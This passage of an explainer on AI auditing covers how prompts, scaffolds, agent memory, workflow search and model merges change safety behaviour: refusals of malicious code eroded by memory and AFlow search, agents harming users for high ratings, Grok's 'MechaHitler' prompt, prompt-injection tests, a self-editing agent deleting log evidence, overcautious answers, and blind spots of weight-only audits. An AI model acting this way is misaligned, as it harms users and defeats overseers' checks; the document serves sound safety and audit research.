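- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
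- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls (the workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers. The workers never see the original question.

The study used four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set for sycophancy, meaning agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous. In total, Gringras scored 60,112 responses.

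| Safe answers (%) | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| All four benchmarks | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ReAct and the critic each lowered the overall score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more unsafe answer for about every 14 questions. Scores fell on BBQ and TruthfulQA but rose by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench.

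The averages hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points overall, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained slightly less than 1 point. On the sycophancy questions, Opus resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, but as with coding scores, a factor that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on one model.

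Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from the format of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the sub-questions almost always leave out the options. The final call then has to choose from a list that the workers' answers didn't address. To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA:

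| Safe answers | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |
| Total (out of 1,000) | 854 | 681 | 784 |

Map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them (about 60%). This is only a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from the format, because the added instruction may have helped too. The remaining 40% could come from splitting up the question, which also removes context. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so the missing options don't explain the loss in every model.

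In a separate experiment, models answered 220 questions both with options and in open-ended form. Without options, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. Accuracy on MMLU, which measures knowledge rather than safety, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. GPT-5.2 looked least sycophantic when the questions had options, but Opus did when they were open-ended. Some of these gaps may come from the grading, since a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones.

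Removing the multiple-choice options raised safety scores in this experiment, but removing them from the workers in map-reduce lowered scores, probably because the workers then gave open-ended answers while the final answer was still multiple-choice. Using several calls did little harm by itself. When three workers each saw the whole question, the multiple-choice total was 772 out of 1,100, the same as with a direct call.

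The scoring method also affects the results. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals. Gringras later compared keyword scoring with a judge model and found that it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The map-reduce loss affects anyone who uses such a scaffold to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is weak evidence that the models would show more bias or spread more misconceptions in conversation. Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest, since Opus 4.6 did most of the work building the test software and was one of the models tested. The map-reduce loss is 5.6 points when Opus is excluded. None of the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities or scheming, and the scaffolds followed common designs rather than ones found by a search.

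### When new context changes the behaviour

Missing options can't explain all the changes in the same study. Some BBQ questions give enough information to answer them, while for others the right answer is that nobody can tell. With the critic, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

A follow-up kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the review instructions. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models chose "unknown" on 31.6% of answerable questions, up from 9.4%, which is excessive caution rather than bias. Strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in every model, by up to 18.7 points.

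**Memory.** An agent's records of its own past work can also weaken its refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement with unintended harmful results. One experiment used SE-Agent, which summarizes strategies from past coding tasks and adds them to later prompts. The agent, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the executor, built up its memory over three rounds on ordinary software problems and then received 160 requests to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

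The second prompt also told the agent to learn from these memories, so the memories' content may not explain the whole drop. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered successful attacks to 13.1%.

In another experiment, the memory contained past actions and their ratings. A customer-service agent might see that refunds had received high ratings, then offer a refund to a customer who had asked only about the exchange policy. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average. They never did so without the memory. A reminder to use independent judgement reduced the rate to 51.4%.

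Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated this test with 11 newer models. The table shows the average across models:

| Unsafe responses (%) | No memory | Memory | Memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any of these conditions, so a misleading memory doesn't affect every model. The reminder's effect also varied by model. In sales, it reduced GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to zero but raised Kimi K2's from 80% to 100%. Each percentage for a single model and field comes from about ten cases, so small differences mean little.

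Shao and colleagues wrote the memories for their main test themselves, and each contained a misleading pattern. The results therefore show how easily such a pattern influences an agent, but not how often one would arise in use. They also ran a simulation in which a service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its unsafe rate had jumped by round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have missed the problem.

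An agent that writes and stores its own tools can repeat an old mistake in a more dangerous setting. For example, it might write a tool that unpacks archive files, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. In 25 pairs of tasks like this, eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, the rate ranged from 24% to 56%.

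The agents did worse when they had to turn public software projects with hidden malicious code into tools. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the best model refused only 7.3% of the time. The newer models adopted such projects in 82% to 95% of cases. A safety reminder reduced the adoption rate from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88.2% to 86.8% for Kimi K2. All the projects were malicious, so the test didn't measure whether the reminder also made the models reject safe code.

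These tool results show careless coding, but they are poor evidence that safety declined. Liu and colleagues report an unsafe rate of zero before the agents began to evolve, but their measure counts only unsafe reuse of a stored tool or adoption of an outside project, and neither could happen at that stage.

**Instructions in a deployed product**

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized on Grok's account and attributed the behaviour to an update in the code upstream of the bot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025).

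Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the update added outdated instructions to the system and was live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments and traced the behaviour to three instructions: not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. xAI removed the code and published the new system prompt.

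People, not an optimizer, wrote these instructions, but the incident still shows how much damage a few lines of text can do without retraining. The only evidence for the cause is xAI's own investigation, and the model also matters, since a different one might have resisted the same instructions. This was the second such incident in two months. According to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's Holocaust denial in May and promised that nobody could change its prompts without review.

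### When a search trades safety for score

The clearest example of a search that reduced safety comes from AFlow, which builds workflows from several model calls. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval's ordinary programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the executor. The search started with a workflow that wrote one answer. The best workflow it found wrote three answers independently and had the model select the best one.

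They then tested both workflows on the 160 requests for malicious code:

| Workflow | Refusals (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| Optimized, three answers and a selection | 5.6 | 83.1 |
| Optimized, with a safety instruction for the selection | 13.1 | 77.5 |

None of the steps looks dangerous, but the selection step favours detailed, complete code, even when the code is malicious. In one case, the model chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate this. The same preference is useful in ordinary programming, where a complete answer is usually better than a partial one.

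A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each answer has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step picks a refusal only when it has no alternative. The workflow then refuses only if all three answers are refusals:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%.

This estimate is close to the measured 5.6%, but it assumes that answers to the same request are independent. A model that refuses once will probably refuse again, so selection alone would leave more refusals than estimated, and other changes in the workflow may have contributed. Extra attempts raise the chance of completing a harmful task, just as they raise pass@k.

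The selection rule affects the refusal rate more than the number of answers does. If the same workflow returned a refusal whenever any of the three answers was a refusal, the rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.363)³, or about 74%, again assuming the answers are independent. The safety instruction made the workflow only slightly more likely to select a refusal, and the refusal rate stayed far below the original 36.3%.

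AFlow's score included no harmful requests, so the search did not select for workflows that preserved refusals. The loss of safety was a side effect and did not inflate the score, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine agent's removal of the markers from its log. It is closer to a merge recipe that loses a safety skill because nobody measured that skill. The evidence is limited to one workflow and one older model. A person could also have written the same three-answer workflow, in which case the cause would be the new scaffold and not the search.

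### Where safety improved

Liu and colleagues found one case in which self-editing made agents safer. They let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could revise their own SOUL file, which contains their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's revised file to four models and tested them with 30 prompt injections, web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent.

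| Model | Successful attacks before (of 30) | After (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

The total number of successful attacks fell from 35 out of 120 to 24. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the content of the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. An agent that spent the same time on a forum full of bad advice might have become less safe. All four results also depend on a single revised file.

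A search can also optimize for safety directly. Gringras cites Rosser and Foerster, who used evolutionary search to find safer multi-agent scaffolds and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety.

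## What audits of model weights can and cannot see

AFlow's search left the executor model's weights unchanged but removed most of the workflow's refusals to write malicious code, so an auditor who examined only the weights would have found nothing new. Other weight-level audits examine the model's internal activity, its behaviour under a standard prompt or its training history, and they miss different things.

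### Four kinds of check

The simplest check is to compare hashes of the weight files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A new prompt or scaffold leaves the hash the same. A merge changes it, but so does a harmless conversion to lower numerical precision, and an auditor can't learn anything about behaviour from the hash.

An auditor who has the base and the source models can sometimes recover a merge recipe. In the earlier example with three weights, the base was (10, 10, 10), the task vectors were (4, −1, 3) and (1, 6, −2), and the merged model was (12.5, 12.5, 10.5). The first two weights give

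4λ₁ + λ₂ = 2.5

−λ₁ + 6λ₂ = 2.5

so both coefficients are 0.5, and the third weight confirms this (3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5). A real model provides billions of equations for a few unknowns, so a wrong guess about the sources would produce a poor fit. TIES and DARE make this harder because they drop some of the changes. Even a known recipe doesn't predict behaviour, as the lost grading skill in Choudhary and colleagues' merges showed.

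Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They depend on the input as well as the weights, so activations recorded under the deployed prompt can reflect that prompt. For example, an auditor might train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize activations associated with deception. The probe might detect the effect of an instruction to mislead users if the auditor runs it on real traffic. If the auditor runs it only on standard test questions, without the deployed prompt, changing that prompt would not affect the results.

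Activations also cover only what happens inside the model, so the ALFWorld program that never called its executor would have produced none. A scaffold can split a harmful task into calls that each look ordinary. A merge changes activations, but a probe trained on one of the source models may not work on the merged one. Auditing activations also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

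Testing a model's behaviour under a standard prompt misses the effects of a newly deployed prompt or scaffold, because the test uses neither. Running the same test on a merged model can reveal the effects of the merge.

A rule that requires reassessment after a training run misses any change made without training. It will miss a merge, for example, unless it also covers all new weights.

| Check | New prompt | New scaffold | Merge |
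|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weight files | Missed | Missed | Detected, but not its effect on behaviour |
| Inspecting activations | Detectable only under the deployed prompt | Detectable only in recorded model calls | Detectable |
| Testing under a standard prompt | Missed | Missed | Detectable if someone tests the merged model |
| Reassessing after training | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |

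Evaluators can narrow the gap through elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for evaluations that uncover everything people can use a model to achieve. But an evaluator can try only the scaffolds available at the time. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench. An evaluator who had tested the original scaffold and added a 20-point safety margin would still have underestimated the final score by about 20 points. The original scaffold was poor, so a careful evaluator would have started from a higher score, but nobody can know in advance how much margin is enough.

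### European rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Providers of the most advanced models, which the law calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic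 risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Search without training almost certainly doesn't count towards the one-third threshold. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and prompt and scaffold search update none. The definition is broader for models with systemic risk, where providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including generating private synthetic training data. The guidelines' examples all concern making weights, and none mentions prompts or scaffolds, although one could argue that the broader definition includes a prompt search before release.

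Counting the search would make little difference anyway. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Take a GEPA search with 6,871 rollouts, and suppose that each uses 10,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 6,871 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is about 1/240,000 of the threshold, so a compute threshold is a poor way to detect outer loops, however broadly regulators define training.

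Under the guidelines, the cumulative compute of a merged model includes the compute that trained the weights it combines, even though merging involves no training run. It is less clear how the one-third test applies to someone who merges two public models with the same base. The merge will usually exceed a third if the second model's entire training counts as part of the modification, but almost never if only its fine-tuning counts. When the original provider does the merging, the result is still legally the same model, and the duty to assess risks continues throughout that model's life.

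The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a different FAQ, in which a modifier's duties can also depend on its operational control over the resulting system. It adds that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on discussions with companies.

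### The Code of Practice covers scaffolds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes much closer to covering scaffold changes. Providers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the law. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk rather than whole systems, but providers who sign it agree to consider the software and computing power that people will foreseeably use with the model.

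Before release, signatories must elicit the model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, such as better scaffolds, prompts and tools, more computation per task, and fine-tuning. Their tests must match the expected use of the model and the skill of people who might misuse it. They also give the AI Office a report with the system prompt and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

A signatory has to update this report when it has grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined those reasons. The Code's examples include access to new tools, more computation per task, and changes in how the model is integrated into other systems, none of which requires training. The signatory also generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it has to finish the new assessment before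 releasing the change.

A large scaffold change by the provider could therefore trigger a reassessment under the Code. The main weakness is that the provider judges whether a change is material. A single selection step that a search adds to a workflow may look minor, even if it removes most refusals. The Code also requires providers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their risk assessment would no longer hold. A provider could use this list to set a measurable trigger, such as a scaffold that raises a hacking test score by more than 10 points.

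The AI Act also has rules for complete systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its new provider. A new scaffold could make a system high-risk without any training. However, the Act's system rules cover only certain uses, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

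### California and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the model. Prompt and scaffold search don't fit well into this count because they don't modify the model itself.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company could choose to count major scaffold changes as substantial, but the definition doesn't clearly require it. The law also covers catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models, so the developer's assessments could extend to internal agents.

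Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examined the frameworks of three leading companies. They found that the companies do test models with scaffolds, but mostly schedule new assessments around training:

| Company and version | Trigger for reassessment | How the framework addresses scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements | No precise safety margin, because the science of evaluation is too immature |
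| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The end of a post-training run | Tests use suitable scaffolds and extra computation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Among others, an agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier | Tests use the best available scaffolds, and the results are only a lower bound |

Effective compute combines the amount of training with improvements in its efficiency. Anthropic's six-month trigger could also cover gains from better scaffolds, if these count as post-training enhancements. But a prompt search can finish in hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run took two weeks, so a system could change a lot before the next assessment.

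OpenAI's trigger is the only one in the table that clearly applies to a scaffold change, and it also covers important agents used only inside the company. But it depends on a judgement about the capability frontier, so it would not cover a scaffold that makes an ordinary product less safe without making it more capable than existing systems.

### The argument for tracking scaffold changes

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues at OnCorps argue that auditors should ask whether an agent can expand the set of edits it can reach. Repeated self-revision must eventually run into diminishing returns unless this set keeps growing.

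The mathematics is simple. Let V be the quality of the agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. All the gains together can't exceed the distance to the top:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(start).

An agent that starts at 0.6 has at most 0.4 left to gain, so it can improve by 0.01 or more in at most 40 rounds. A similar limit applies to any fixed gain, however small, so the agent's gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

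On a scale that ends at 1, however, gains must shrink even if the agent keeps writing better tools, so we can't tell from the inequality alone whether a scaffold is fixed or growing. The reachable set determines where progress stops. A fixed scaffold might level off at 0.7, and a new tool might then let the same model reach 0.9.

The argument for auditing scaffolds rests on two assumptions about an agent with fixed weights W and a scaffold C that can change:

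1. **Expandability.** Rewriting C can enlarge the set of reachable edits without changing W.
2. **An ultimate ceiling.** For given weights, there is a best quality V*(W) that the agent can't exceed with any scaffold it can construct.

In one example, a test fails at random, so an agent can't tell whether its patches work. The agent writes a script that isolates the test and keeps the script for later rounds. It can now check patches that it couldn't check before, although its weights are the same. If both assumptions hold, fixed weights guarantee that progress will stop eventually, but it could still jump sharply before then, and an auditor who checks only the weights would miss those jumps.

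Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how current agents improve by giving Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, and Haiku's from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033. Part of the decline is automatic, because the average includes tasks the agent had already solved, which can't improve further.

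In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also tended to fall from one commit to the next. The same was true of 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools, so the pattern may just reflect how people and agents edit code. Neither dataset tests the first assumption, because neither compares different scaffolds on the same model.

### The experiment that nobody has run

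Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would do so. One model would attempt the same tasks with four scaffolds, each of which adds an ability to the one before:

- **S0:** The model works without tools.
- **S1:** It gets a way to test its code.
- **S2:** It gains code search as well.
- **S3:** It can build its own tools while it works and reuse them in later rounds.

The researchers would run every round even after the agent had solved the task, which avoids the problem with the averages. They would record the gain per round and pass@k, using pass@k as a proxy for the reachable set because nobody can measure that set directly.

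They predict that pass@k will level off within S0, S1 and S2, but at a higher level wherever a new tool extends what the agent can do. Only with S3 could that level rise during a run. The hypothesis fails if pass@k is the same for all four scaffolds, or if, whatever tools the agent has, gains decline as they do in human programming. They have specified this experiment but not run it.

Other work gives the first assumption some support. On one HotpotQA question, Kim and colleagues' tuned scaffold nearly always found an article that the original scaffold missed in every attempt. In Wang and colleagues' tests on new games, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it could revise its memory and write tools than with a fixed scaffold. The game experiment resembles S3, but it did not measure how many games the fixed scaffold would have solved with repeated attempts.

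### Do fixed weights impose a ceiling?

The second assumption is trivially true in one sense. If quality can't exceed 1, there is always a best achievable value, even if it is 1. But this ceiling is reassuring only if it is below the level at which the system becomes dangerous, and nobody knows how to calculate V*(W).

Some evidence suggests that weights limit what a scaffold can add. Kim and colleagues' tuned scaffolds never beat stronger models on the hardest tasks, HyperAgents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and Ministral 3 8B still scored zero on sensor data after its scaffold had been tuned. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process, which beat methods such as GEPA with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. But all these searches had limited budgets, so a longer search or a better idea might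 have achieved more.

A scaffold can also do work that the executor can't. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the ALFWorld program, which played the game without its executor, so the executor's weights didn't limit the result. The ceiling therefore depends on every model that helps write or run the system, as well as its databases and outside tools.

The assumption fails completely if an agent can train models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss SEAL, a method in which a model writes training data to update its own weights. An agent with access to processors could also fine-tune a second model and call it as a tool. The agent's original weights would still pass a hash check, but the system would contain new weights the auditor had never examined.

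Fixed weights probably limit what many agents can achieve. But the limit is unknown and may be far above current performance, so an auditor can't use it in place of testing.

### Practical remedies

The first remedy is to give each release a version number that covers the whole system: the weights, prompts, scaffold code, tools, sampling settings and any merge recipe. A single hash of these files would show whether anything had changed, and comparing them with the previous version would show what. Prompts and code are easier to read than weights, although a reader can still miss a harmful change.

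Versions are easy to store but harder to define for agents that write their own memory, because the system changes with every task. The developer can save regular snapshots or retest the agent after it adds a set amount of memory. An outside search service can also change without the developer's knowledge.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, already records the scaffold as a list of steps and tools plus a description of the computing environment. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that Inspect doesn't record whether an agent expanded its own abilities during a task.

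The second remedy is to keep a log of the search that records every candidate, its parent, its scores, and the tasks and computation it used. The number of candidates helps an auditor estimate selection bias, and rejected candidates may reveal flaws in the reward. The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it, or the agent could delete evidence, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Reading the log takes the most work. Meta-Harness can produce ten million tokens of records in one evaluation, so 40 evaluations would produce 400 million. At about four characters per token, that takes only 1.6 gigabytes to store, but it is far too much for a person to read. Automated auditors can search it, but they miss some tampering and raise many false alarms.

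Third, developers should test the exact combination of model, prompts and scaffold they deploy. Gringras calls testing each scaffold a minimum requirement and argues against basing release decisions on one overall safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether an overall score distinguishes safer models well or not at all.

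The number of responses needed grows with the number of combinations. Gringras used about 2,500 responses for each combination of model and configuration. At that rate, a company with five models, four scaffolds and three prompts would need about 150,000 responses to test all 60 combinations. It can reduce this number by testing only the combinations it deploys.

A smaller test can still catch a large loss of safety. Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the developer compares two versions on 160 requests each. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

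√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 160) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

so a drop of less than about 7 points could easily be noise. AFlow's 31-point drop would have been obvious. Finding a drop of 2 or 3 points would require thousands of requests.

Published results should also name the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend either comparing all models in one disclosed scaffold or testing several models in several scaffolds. They cite SWE-bench Pro results where six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of scaffold. An auditor who doesn't know which scaffold produced a score can't tell whether the score applies to the deployed product.

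Finally, developers can reassess a system after a large scaffold change. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of a change's size, since three instructions were enough to cause Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. Better triggers include a new tool, wider permissions, the ability to keep self-written tools, much more computation per task, or a clear jump on a short capability test. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion would cause false alarms, because an agent can stop improving even while it expands its scaffold.

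A full assessment after every edit would be impossible for many systems. Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 rounds of edits in two weeks. A workable compromise is to run a short automated test on every version and a full assessment when that test or one of the other triggers indicates a major change. An agent that edits itself could continue its search in an isolated environment while users keep the last version that passed.

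### Changes the model's maker never sees

These remedies are easiest when one company controls both the model and the scaffold. But thousands of other developers build products on the same model. The maker of a closed model can see the requests that reach it, but not the code that produced them or what that code does with the answers. The maker of an open-weight model may not even know that a product exists. The Code of Practice reflects this by requiring providers to document integrations only as far as they know about them.

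The developer who builds the product is better placed than the model's maker to keep versions and test the complete system. The maker can help by publishing the scaffolds and prompts used for its own safety results, so that others know which conditions those results cover. It may also have to inspect activations for customers who can't. CERRE warns that downstream changes can create work for the original provider, even one outside the high-risk categories.

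How much small developers have to record and test should depend on what could go wrong. A shop that sorts customers' messages needs little more than a saved prompt and a set of labelled test messages. An agent that can spend money, run code or change its own tools needs much more, even if a small company built it.

None of this helps with people who deliberately build harmful systems, since they won't report their scaffolds. Makers of closed models can check requests for misuse and block accounts. Because makers of open-weight models can't withdraw downloaded copies, they have to test before release with scaffolds at least as good as an attacker could build. They also have to leave a margin for better scaffolds that a later search might find.
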